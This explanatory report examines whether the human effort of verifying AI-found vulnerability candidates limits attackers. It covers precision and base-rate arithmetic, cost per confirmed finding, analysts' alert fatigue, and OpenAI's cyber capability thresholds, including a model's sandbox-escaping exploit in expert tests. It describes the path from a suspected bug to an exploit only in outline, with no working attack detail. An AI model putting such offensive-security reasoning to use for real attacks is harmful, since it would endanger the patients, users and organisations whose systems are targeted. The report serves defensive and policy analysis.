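# Does human checking capacity limit what attackers gain from AI vulnerability finders?

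## What lies between a suspected bug and a usable attack?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended, such as handing over private records. Security researchers look for vulnerabilities so that the software's makers can fix them, while criminals and intelligence services look for them to use in attacks. For decades the search was slow and depended on scarce experts, but AI systems built on large language models have made much of it fast and cheap. In *SoK*, a review of the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) counted 89,749 new entries in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities, from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Most entries do not name the tool that found the flaw, so nobody can yet say how much of the rise is due to AI.

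AI tools also report many flaws that don't exist, so a person or a program has to pick out the real ones. How much this work holds attackers back depends on which steps lie between a suspected bug and a usable attack, and on who needs each step.

### One bug, from suspicion to attack

Suppose a hospital runs a website where patients can upload photos, and the site uses a free software library to shrink them. One function in the library copies each photo's caption into a fixed-size block of memory. An AI tool scans the library's source code and reports that a long caption might overflow into the memory next to it. This report is a *candidate*, meaning a suspected vulnerability that no person or program has checked.

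*Verification* means deciding whether the candidate is real, by reading the code or running a test. The candidate could fail this check because an earlier function already shortens long captions, or because the released version of the library leaves out the suspect function. Or the captions may come only from hospital staff, so an outsider can't supply a long one. If a reviewer finds an earlier function that shortens captions but skips one rarely used photo format, the candidate becomes a *confirmed finding*.

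The next step is a *proof of vulnerability*, an input or procedure that demonstrably triggers the flaw. Here it is a photo file in the rare format with a very long caption. The reviewer runs the library on the file while a second program checks for memory errors, and the second program reports one. An automatic test that shows whether the proof worked is called a *test oracle*.

So far the file can do little more than crash the photo page. An *exploit* is a working method that uses the vulnerability to gain access, control or money. To write one, the attacker has to turn an accidental spill of memory into something predictable, despite the protections in modern systems. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) complain that public debate lumps all these stages together under the word "bug". They point out that a crashing input may give an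 attacker nothing useful to build on, and that an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended target. Their example is from early 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Several hundred attempts at writing exploits produced only two crude ones, and those worked only in a test environment with security features removed.

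In 2024 the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, which are vulnerabilities with no patch. Pesoli and colleagues interpret the price list to mean that buyers were paying for exclusive methods that work, and that a bug report alone would have sold for far less.

To *attack* the hospital, the attacker must also learn that it uses a vulnerable version of the library with the rare format switched on. The attacker must then get the upload past the hospital's filters and reach the patient records without setting off an alarm.

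The order of the steps can change. A tool that runs the program may produce the file that crashes it before anyone has read the code. An attacker may skip verification and go straight to writing an exploit, because a working exploit proves that the vulnerability is real.

### Where the defender's path turns off

Attackers and defenders can follow the same steps up to the proof of vulnerability. After that, a defender has little use for an exploit, except as evidence that the flaw deserves priority. The finder reports the flaw to the library's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers. The maintainers do *triage*, which means verifying reports, removing duplicates, rating severity and deciding what to handle first. Then they write a patch, test it and publish a new release. The hospital's patients are no safer until the hospital installs that release.

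Each of these steps can go wrong. A patch must remove the cause of the flaw without breaking the software, and it can pass the available tests without doing so. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the vulnerability. In large organisations, a patch for software on users' computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines.

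Finders usually keep details secret for a fixed period, commonly 90 days, so maintainers can publish a fix first. The custom rests on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. An older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year supported that assumption. But in October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the secrecy period ended.

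The patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Lbath and colleagues describe demonstrations in which AI models built exploits from published fixes within hours. An attacker who starts from a patch doesn't need to verify the flaw, since the maintainers have already done so. Every computer that still lacks the patch is a possible target.

### Right flags and wrong flags

How much checking a tool creates depends on how often it is right. Suppose the tool in the invented case examined 10,000 places in the library's code, 20 of which contain a vulnerability, and flagged 80 places.

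| | Really vulnerable | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 (right) | 64 (false alarms) | 80 |
| Not flagged | 4 (missed) | 9,916 (rightly left alone) | 9,920 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of reported candidates that are real, here 16 of 80, or 20%. *Recall* is the share of real vulnerabilities that the tool reports, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless places that the tool wrongly flags, here 64 of 9,980, or about 0.6%. People often confuse it with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 80% here. The two figures differ so much because the *base rate*, the share of examined places that contain a vulnerability, is only 0.2%. With so few vulnerabilities to find, the tool raises more false alarms than true ones even though it rarely flags harmless code.

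Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a tool has missed in real software, so Lbath and colleagues grade AI systems by precision, the share of reports that are real. Reviewers can measure this by checking each report, and it also gives a rough idea of how much human review the reports still need. The share confirmed as real ranges from about 5% at the file-transfer tool curl in 2025 to 97% at the encryption library wolfSSL.

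*Offensive uplift* is the extra harm an AI tool lets attackers do. If thieves can already enter the hospital's system with a stolen password, a new flaw in the photo library may add very little. A *binding constraint* is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process, so speeding up any other step changes little.

### Why people did the checking

Long before language models, automated tools were producing more suspected bugs than people could comfortably check. A *static analyser* examines code without running it and flags suspicious patterns. It may flag the caption function without being able to tell that another function, three files away, prevents the danger. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. A crash is stronger evidence because it shows that something went wrong, but a person still has to work out whether an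 outsider could cause it and whether anyone could gain from it. Lbath and colleagues say that triage, proof and repair remained the work of human experts because so many of these candidates were false positives.

Some flaws never cause a crash. If a bug in the hospital's site let one patient open another's file, the program would run normally and a memory-error detector would report nothing. To recognise the flaw, a reviewer would need to know that application's rules for who may see which file. Pesoli and colleagues expect logic bugs like this to be harder for automated tools than memory errors.

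### The claim, and who disputes it

This history suggests, reassuringly, that an AI tool that finds more candidates but is often wrong adds little if people must check every one. A reviewer who can check ten candidates a day will confirm about two when precision is 20%, whether eighty are waiting or eight thousand. When checking is the limit, higher precision increases the number of confirmed bugs, while higher recall only lengthens the queue.

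The claim needs two things to be true. Checking must require people, and attackers must need it about as much as defenders do.

The clearest statement that people are the limit comes from SRLabs, a security firm that audits code. Its *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* describes security as a "human-limited" pipeline of verification. In the firm's own audits, AI gives useful leads, but confirming them and putting them in context still takes the most effort. Its auditors therefore study a system by hand first and bring AI in late, mainly to catch what they missed. SRLabs discusses auditors and maintainers but not how attackers work. Applying its argument to attackers is an inference, though a natural one, since a criminal group also has a limited number of skilled people. The firm leaves open whether AI could take over some of the checking and patching,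 and thinks that reliable tools for narrow classes of flaw might shift the bottleneck.

Others think checking burdens defenders much more than attackers. A maintainer who receives a false report may have to trace unfamiliar code, test several versions and try to reproduce the problem before rejecting it. An attacker can drop any candidate that looks like hard work, and needs only one that succeeds. Pesoli and colleagues come closest to this view. They warn of a "new asymmetry" in which attackers and wealthy defenders can find bugs more cheaply, while many open-source maintainers cannot afford to run the same tools and must deal with the reports that other people's tools produce. But they think cheaper bug finding does not raise attackers' capability in proportion, because a reliable exploit still takes effort and stolen passwords and already known vulnerabilities often offer an easier way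 in.

The most direct challenge is that machines can now do the checking. Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI agents, meaning models that plan and carry out a task with tools, have found, verified and patched vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. Developers now train models for this: OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model in November 2026 that the company trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. If such systems are dependable, low precision takes up computing time instead of expert time, and the reassuring claim loses its main support. However, on the scale that Lbath and colleagues use, "without human intervention" means that the agent completes the task on a given target by itself, even if a person checks the results afterwards. The rating alone therefore cannot show that the person is unnecessary. That also depends on how often the agent's verdicts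 are right, which Lbath and colleagues grade separately.

### Human intervention in OpenAI's threat model

The dispute matters to AI developers because they use threat models to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A threat model describes who could do what harm with a system, and by which steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's policy on severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Version 2 (April 2025) sets two thresholds for cyber capability.

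A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, given tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches this threshold if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets from only a high-level goal. OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

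Neither threshold mentions precision or recall, but the claim about checking applies to both thresholds. If a person has to confirm each candidate, a model that produces thousands of them leaves a bottleneck in place, and it fails the Critical threshold's zero-day condition however many bugs it finds. A model whose initial candidates are mostly wrong can still meet that condition if it tests them itself and discards the false ones. The framework's counterpart to offensive uplift is the requirement that a danger be "net new" for OpenAI to track it closely, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.

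OpenAI has since had to apply the upper threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. Its predecessors, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High at most. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised a revision of the framework, but the company judged Astra against the existing wording. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. The company released Astra two days later with stronger protections against harmful use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

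The evidence included expert-led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. Six months earlier, the published result for Firefox had been two crude exploits with security features removed. OpenAI says Astra can find and exploit flaws "without a person guiding each step". That wording is looser than the framework's and leaves room for someone to inspect the result. But once an exploit has run commands on the test machine, that person no longer has to decide whether the vulnerability is real.

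## When does precision matter more than recall?

Most candidate vulnerabilities come without a working exploit to prove them, so anyone who wants to use them must decide how many to check and which to check first. Whether a high-precision or a high-recall tool yields more confirmed findings depends on how rare vulnerabilities are in the code and how many candidates reviewers can check.

### From base rate to precision

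Suppose a tool examines N functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program. Write b for the base rate, r for the tool's recall and f for its false-positive rate. The tool then raises rbN correct flags and f(1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives precision, p, and N cancels out:

p = rb / (rb + (1 − b)f)

If a tool with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate scans 100,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable, it flags 80 of the vulnerable functions and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of its 1,079 flags are right, a precision of 7.4%, even though it judges 99% of the harmless functions correctly.

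Perfect recall would barely help, because it would add 20 correct flags to a list that still contains 999 false ones, raising precision to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would leave about 100 false flags and raise precision to 44%.

The odds that a flag is right equal b/(1 − b) multiplied by r/f, where b is the base rate of vulnerabilities, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Doubling recall therefore improves precision exactly as much as halving the false-positive rate. But recall cannot exceed 100%, so a tool that already finds 80% of the vulnerabilities can raise these odds by a factor of at most 1.25 through better recall. Its false-positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which would raise the odds by the same factor.

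Precision also depends on how much of the tested code is vulnerable. *SAGA* (2026), which presents a static analyser, gives the example of a tool that finds 90% of vulnerable locations and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones. Its precision is 82% if half the locations are vulnerable, but 33% if one in ten is. *AEGIS* (2026) points out that a tool that flags every function has 50% precision and perfect recall on a test set that is half vulnerable. On the 100,000 functions above, that tool's precision would be 0.1%.

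Accuracy, by contrast, can make a useless tool look good. In the benchmark that *VulValidate* (2026) released, 2.96% of 537,591 code samples are vulnerable, so a program that labels every sample harmless is 97% accurate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, rejected accuracy for this reason. They also rejected F1, a common score that weights precision and recall equally, because it can hide an unmanageable number of false alarms. They proposed capping the false-positive rate, for instance at 0.5%, and measuring how many vulnerabilities a tool misses. CodeBERT, an early code model, had a respectable F1 of 63% on an older dataset but missed 82% of the vulnerabilities under the 0.5% cap.

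Even with a cap on the false-positive rate, precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of functions that are vulnerable. In Ding and colleagues' dataset, that share is about 3%. A tool with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would reach 83% precision there, but only 14% on the example's 100,000 functions, where vulnerable functions are rarer.

Counting functions is a simplification. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) found that in almost all cases nobody can tell whether a function is vulnerable without seeing the code that calls it. The choice of unit also changes the false-positive rate. If the 100,000 functions contain a million lines and the tool judges each line separately, 999 false flags are a rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, but reviewers still have the same number of flags to check.

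### A limit of 100 checks

Suppose a team can check only 100 flags. It picks them at random from the tool's list and judges each one correctly. The table shows how many confirmed findings the team can expect, and how many it would get by checking every flag.

| Tool | Flags | Precision | Confirmed with 100 checks | Confirmed with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 1,079 | 7.4% | 7 | 80 |
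| 100% recall, 1% false-positive rate | 1,099 | 9.1% | 9 | 100 |
| 80% recall, 0.1% false-positive rate | 180 | 44% | 44 | 80 |

Precision matters more than recall when the list is longer than the number of checks the team can make, K. The team can then expect to find K × p real vulnerabilities, where p is precision. If the team can check the whole list, the expected number is rbN, which depends on recall, r, but not on the false-positive rate.

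For a team choosing between tools, the changeover from precision to recall comes later than this suggests. With the tool that has few false alarms, the team confirms all 80 of the vulnerabilities it reports after 180 checks. With the perfect-recall tool, confirming 80 takes about 880 checks. A team that can make 500 checks would therefore confirm more vulnerabilities with the first tool (80) than with the second (about 45).

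In an experiment with real vulnerabilities, the best method also depended on how many findings a reviewer could read. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, compared several ways of using one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 functions with known flaws. Their own method, Creed, has the model infer the developer's assumptions and look for conditions that break them. If a reviewer read only the first finding for each function, the model's ordinary reasoning mode did best, finding 27 of the 50 known flaws to Creed's 23. Creed led by 34 to 29 with two findings per function, and by 39 to 34 when every finding was read. Because all 50 functions were vulnerable, the experiment cannot show how either method would perform at a realistic base rate of vulnerabilities.

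Some developers of security tools think recall should count for far more than precision. In *RealVuln*, Pellew and Raza (2026) give it nine times the weight, arguing that a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach while a false alarm only takes up an analyst's time. Their own company's scanner beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7 under this weighting, but loses by 52.4 to 60.9 when recall and precision are weighted equally.

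Pellew and Raza prefer a scanner that finds 90% of vulnerabilities with 30% precision to one that finds 40% with 90% precision. In code with 100 vulnerabilities, the thorough scanner would produce 300 reports and the precise one about 44. A team that can check all 300 reports confirms 90 vulnerabilities with the thorough scanner and 40 with the precise one, so their preference is right for that team. A team that can check only 100 reports confirms 30 with the thorough scanner and 40 with the precise one, so the precise scanner is better for that team. Pellew and Raza's score uses a fixed weight of nine and doesn't account for how many reports a team can check, so it suits only teams with plenty of capacity.

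Tests that measure only recall don't show which AI agent a team should use when it can't check every finding. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), for example, reports what share of known vulnerabilities each agent found, and acknowledges that its method cannot assess precision. Its results help a team that can check everything, but a team that can check only 100 findings also needs to know how many of them are likely to be real.

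### Reading the likeliest candidates first

Few reviewers would pick flags at random if the tool also gave a confidence score for each. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) distinguishes two uses of such a score. *Classification* reports every candidate above a threshold. *Ranking* only orders the candidates, so that reviewers read the most promising first. A score can be good enough for ranking even if no threshold reliably separates real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

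When flags are ranked, the team's result depends on precision among the flags it checks, and false alarms further down don't matter. In the example, a perfect order would put all 80 real vulnerabilities at the top of the 1,079 flags, so 100 checks would confirm 80 instead of seven. Ranking therefore weakens the case for a cautious tool, because a developer can let the tool flag more code to gain recall, provided that the additional false alarms rank at the bottom. With unlimited checks, ranking changes only how soon the team finds each vulnerability.

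Real confidence scores are imperfect. In *RuleForge* (2026), a language model judged 100 automatically generated rules for detecting web vulnerabilities. Its score had an AUROC of 0.75, which means a randomly chosen good rule outscored a randomly chosen bad one three times out of four. If the scores of real and false flags in the example followed bell curves of equal width with the same AUROC, the top 100 flags would contain about 25 real vulnerabilities. That is more than three times as many as 100 randomly chosen flags would contain, even though the tool and its overall precision are the same. But this score was tested on detection rules, and a score may work less well on possible bugs in code.

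To know when to stop reading, a team also needs *calibrated* probabilities. For example, about 80% of the candidates rated at 80% should turn out to be real. The *RuleForge* score was off by 17 percentage points on average. A team could still use a score like that to choose which candidate to read next, but it might stop too early or too late.

Developers can also shorten the list by having other models discard doubtful findings, though the loss of real flaws can outweigh the reading saved. Liu and Böhme passed Creed's findings through a panel of AI agents that debated and filtered them. This cut the number of findings a reviewer had to read per known flaw from 7.9 to 2.8, but it also cut the number of known flaws found from 39 to 18. Reading only Creed's first finding for each function, with no filter, caught 23 known flaws and required reading 2.2 findings for each.

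*LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review, found fewer studies of how to order vulnerabilities for repair than of how to rate their severity. It recommends that future work report ranking and calibration as well as accuracy.

### Axelsson's false alarms

The argument that false alarms matter most predates AI bug finders. In 2000, the engineer Stefan Axelsson applied it to software that watches a computer network for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The *base-rate fallacy* is the habit of ignoring how rare a thing is when judging evidence for it. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

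He then imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so only one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. Lowering its detection rate from 100% to 70% reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66% to 58%. But with 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms are correct. Axelsson concluded that a detector's performance is limited almost entirely by how well it suppresses false alarms, rather than by how well it recognises intrusions.

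This conclusion depends on an assumption about people as well as on arithmetic. Axelsson assumed a site with a single security officer, who probably has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms. But at the false-alarm rate Axelsson demanded, the site would see only a handful of alarms a day, and he accepted that the officer could in theory investigate them all. By the capacity rule, recall should then matter more than precision. Axelsson disagreed because he expected frequent false alarms to make the officer stop believing the alarms. He based this expectation on studies of power stations and factories, and noted that nobody had yet tested it in intrusion detection.

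Intrusion alarms are also more urgent than candidate vulnerabilities. An alarm loses much of its value if nobody responds while the intruder is still there, but a candidate vulnerability can wait for months and remain useful until somebody patches the flaw or rewrites the code. A shortage of reviewers therefore delays some findings that Axelsson's security officer would have lost altogether.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argued that a required false-alarm level is an incomplete measure because the right level depends on what each kind of mistake costs. They considered a site where missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. Responding is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alarm is right exceeds about one in 500. They applied this to a simulated air force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions.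 At its best setting, one detector caught 72% of intrusions, but by the formula above only about 24% of its alarms would have been right.

Their answer suits an organisation that can buy another response whenever one is worth its price. Their model does not limit the number of responses, so it would not help an officer who has no time for another.

### The price of a confirmed finding

If money can buy more checking, the limit becomes a cost. Pesoli and colleagues put this into a formula for AI bug finding:

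cost per validated finding = (generation cost + validation cost) / (candidates × share that are real)

Generation cost covers the model's computing time and the tools around it. Validation cost is the number of candidates, multiplied by the hours needed to check each one and by the checker's hourly cost. The share that are real is precision. Rearranging the formula splits the cost per finding into two parts:

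cost per validated finding = generation cost / number of real findings + cost of one check / precision

The number of real findings, and therefore recall, appears only in the first part of the formula. If generating candidates costs little compared with checking them, that part is small and the price depends mostly on precision. At $150 per check, the original tool in the example needs about $2,020 of checking for each confirmed finding. Perfect recall would reduce this to about $1,650, and the lower false-positive rate would reduce it to about $340. The formula applies whether a person or a program does the checking, so an automatic filter could change the result by making each check cheaper.

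Pesoli and colleagues apply the formula to the Firefox campaign. Anthropic scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker, which accepted 22 vulnerabilities from them. That is a precision of 19.6%, or about five reports per accepted vulnerability. If each report took half an hour to two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, checking would have cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted vulnerability. Nobody has published the cost of the scan, but if it was between $5,000 and $20,000, it added $227 to $909 per accepted vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues offer these ranges for orientation only, but the ranges suggest that checking can cost as much as the AI or more.

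The 19.6% figure covers only submitted reports, not any candidates that Anthropic may have discarded before submitting. Pesoli and colleagues want developers to also publish the number of raw candidates and the hours spent checking, because a high acceptance rate can hide much earlier work.

Under this formula, a cheaper model can raise the cost of each confirmed vulnerability. Suppose one model produces 1,000 candidates for $10,000, and 20% are real. If checking each candidate costs $150, a confirmed finding costs $800. A second model produces 1,000 candidates for $1,000, but only 10% are real. It saves $9,000 on generation but raises the cost of a confirmed finding to $1,510.

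Cost per finding is an average over the bugs a tool reports, so it excludes the ones the tool missed. A tool that reports one obvious bug and misses 99 others may look like good value. A buyer who needs to find most of the vulnerabilities in a program also has to consider recall.

### Unequal bugs, fallible checkers and repeated mistakes

All these calculations count confirmed findings equally, regardless of their value. Mozilla rated 14 of the 22 Firefox vulnerabilities as high severity, so there were eight reports for each high-severity vulnerability, compared with five for each vulnerability of any severity. Differences in value can reverse the comparison between tools. Suppose half of the original tool's confirmed findings are exploitable, but only 5% of those from the tool with few false alarms. With 100 checks, the original tool yields nearly four exploitable vulnerabilities, and the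 tool with few false alarms yields about two. This matters especially to an attacker who needs only one usable bug.

A tool may also gain precision by reporting only what is easy to prove. Forty of the 50 vulnerabilities in Liu and Böhme's sample did not involve memory errors. A tool that reports only the memory errors it can trigger would rarely be wrong, but it would miss all 40.

The calculations also assume that reviewers never err. If they do, the base-rate problem returns at the checking stage. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real vulnerabilities and wrongly accept 5% of false alarms. From 100 of the original tool's flags, they accept about seven real vulnerabilities and nearly five false ones, so about 41% of their "confirmed" findings are wrong. From 100 of the more precise tool's flags, they accept about 40 real vulnerabilities and three false ones, so 6.5% are wrong. Low precision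 therefore produces fewer confirmed findings and makes each one less trustworthy, even if fatigue doesn't make the reviewers less accurate.

Careful people make mistakes when identifying vulnerable code. When Ding and colleagues rechecked 50 functions that a widely used dataset listed as vulnerable, only 24% of the labels were right. Human annotators had wrongly identified many code changes as security fixes, and an automatic rule then labelled every function in those changes as vulnerable. In another dataset, which experts had labelled function by function, 94% of the labels were right.

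Graders can also underestimate a tool's precision. In Liu and Böhme's test, 27 of Creed's first findings did not match the known flaw, so its precision appeared to be 46%. The researchers then read those 27 findings themselves and found that 14 described other real vulnerabilities, which raised the precision to 74%.

The remaining assumption is that each flag is right or wrong independently of the others. *Correlation Exploitation in Error Ranking* (Kremenek, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2004) tested this on static analysers' reports for Linux and a large commercial program. For Linux, 65% of all reports were real bugs. If a reviewer had confirmed one bug in a function, the chance that another report in the same function was real rose to 91%. False alarms also clustered. In one extreme case, an analyser that mishandled a single locking pattern raised 14 false alarms in the same file.

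When false alarms cluster, a reviewer who understands one can often dismiss its neighbours. Kremenek and colleagues built a program that re-ranked the remaining reports after every check. With it, reviewers met on average two to eight times fewer false alarms before each bug than with a random order. Reviewing 999 false flags may therefore take much less work than 999 separate checks, if a few misunderstandings caused most of them. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because their mistakes may not repeat as regularly as those of a fixed rule.

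A second tool is less useful for confirming the first tool's findings when their errors are correlated. Ulvila and Gaffney analysed pairs of detectors and assumed that their errors were independent. If two independent tools each have 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, then in the example they both flag 64 real vulnerabilities and only about ten harmless functions, a precision of 86%. If the tools make exactly the same mistakes, precision stays at 7.4%, the same as for one tool alone. The precision of two AI tools built on the same model could fall anywhere between those figures.

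## How well do people check long streams of mostly false alarms?

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer's hundredth check is as good as the first, but Axelsson expected frequent false alarms to destroy a security officer's trust in the alarms. Researchers have since studied people who screen security alarms, people who look for rare targets in images, and programmers who receive automatic bug reports. Hardly any of this work concerns people who check candidate vulnerabilities, so its relevance depends on how similar the jobs are.

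### Work in a security operations centre

A *security operations centre*, or SOC, is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Detection tools raise an alert when activity matches a rule, such as one account logging in from two countries within an hour. Junior analysts examine each alert and either close it or pass it to a more experienced colleague. If an analyst closes an alert about a real attack, the intruder may carry on unnoticed.

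Real attacks account for a tiny share of alerts. Yang, Iyer and Wang collected 115 million alerts from the network of one security operations center (SOC) between 2018 and 2022, a period with 11 known successful attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 works, cites a measurement from a large SOC in which about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

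Ndichu and colleagues attribute *alert fatigue* to detection rules that are designed to miss as little as possible and so produce more alerts than the limited number of analysts can check. They say a security operations centre (SOC) has alert fatigue when too many alerts go uninvestigated, when analysts wrongly treat too many harmless alerts as malicious, or when analysts' accuracy falls too far during a shift. The term therefore covers both a shortage of staff and a decline in judgement. The shortage is well documented, but Ndichu and colleagues cite only practitioners' reports and analysts' own impressions as evidence of the decline.

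Analysts who can't keep up with alerts silence whole categories of them, or look only at the ones a tool rates as severe. A careful intruder can exploit either habit.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

The best-known study of these analysts, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), is based on what they said about their work. It surveyed 20 SOC practitioners, then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of which monitored other organisations for a fee. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 18 agreed that people must stay involved in detecting and analysing possible attacks.

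The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, who told the interviewers that "99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is the analyst's impression, and others' reports varied. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, while another judged 50 out of 200 to be legitimate.

The researchers learned that most of these "false positives" were what one interviewee called *benign triggers*. The activity matches the detection rule exactly, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for it. For example, some rules correctly spot outdated versions of Java, but many companies know they run old versions and have decided to keep them. One customer sold a piece of furniture whose name looked like a database command, so every sale set off a database attack alarm.

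An analyst has to know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger. One team investigated a large flow of data to an unfamiliar company before discovering that its customer had just bought that company. Another investigated strange network traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told the analysts about.

Analysts who monitored other companies' networks also reported almost anything suspicious, even alarms they doubted, because they worried about fines and looking incompetent. This pressure leads to too many reports, whereas Axelsson feared that analysts would ignore alarms.

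Alahmadi and colleagues open with the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, in which intruders stole credit card data. Target's new $1.6 million detection system caught their malware, and a security operations center in Bangalore passed the alarm to another in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The Minneapolis staff may have ignored the alarm because they distrusted the tool, but a single case can't establish that.

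The interviews can't establish it either, because nobody tested how many attacks the analysts missed. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly in Britain. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem. Part of the disagreement may come from whether analysts count benign triggers as false positives.

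### Missing what is rare

In a typical visual-search experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have raised miss rates from 10% to 30% or 40% just by making targets rarer.

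When targets are rare, people could miss them more often because they become worse at telling targets from other objects, or because they want more evidence before they say "present". Caruso and colleagues separated these explanations by pooling 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the amount of evidence people wanted by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from other objects. People who want more evidence miss more targets, but they usually raise fewer false alarms.

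The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that weaker results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. SOC analysts seldom get feedback that quickly, so their shift may be smaller than in the laboratory. On the other hand, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of images in most of these experiments, and Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grows as targets become rarer. Few experiments have tested rates below 1%, let alone one in 10,000.

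Expertise offers little protection against missing rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe showed specialists the same breast cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% when a large share of the images showed cancer.

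In 2018 two US researchers, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock, published a test of whether people miss more cyberattacks when attacks are rarer. Participants in a simulated office job each handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock called this a "prevalence paradox", because a better email filter makes attacks rarer and so makes people worse at spotting those that get through. But the participants were 33 students, according to Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), and each person in the 1% group saw only three attacks. If the groups were equal in size, the main result depends on about 33 malicious emails.

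People's attention also declines the longer they watch for rare events, an effect called *vigilance decrement*. In a classic wartime experiment, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their correct detections fell by 10% in the first half hour. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) report in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* that a trained network analyst's performance can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. The evidence comes from an experiment in which 20 people watched a graph of traffic while looking out for three memorised network addresses, in 40-minute sessions. Guidetti and colleagues consider this task far simpler than real analysis, and they found only three test tasks of this kind, all belonging to the US Air Force.

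Boredom may link the two problems. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

### Programmers who stop reading

Static analysers offer a closer comparison because their users check possible bugs. Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) wrote *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* about selling their analyser, Coverity, to other companies. In their experience, programmers began to ignore the tool once more than about 30% of its reports were false. Distrust also led programmers to dismiss complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further.

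The company therefore aimed to keep false reports below 20% for its established checks. It usually chose raising fewer false alarms over finding more bugs. For years it also left out checks for errors in how simultaneous tasks interact. The analyser could find these errors, but many users did not believe the reports because they could not follow the explanations.

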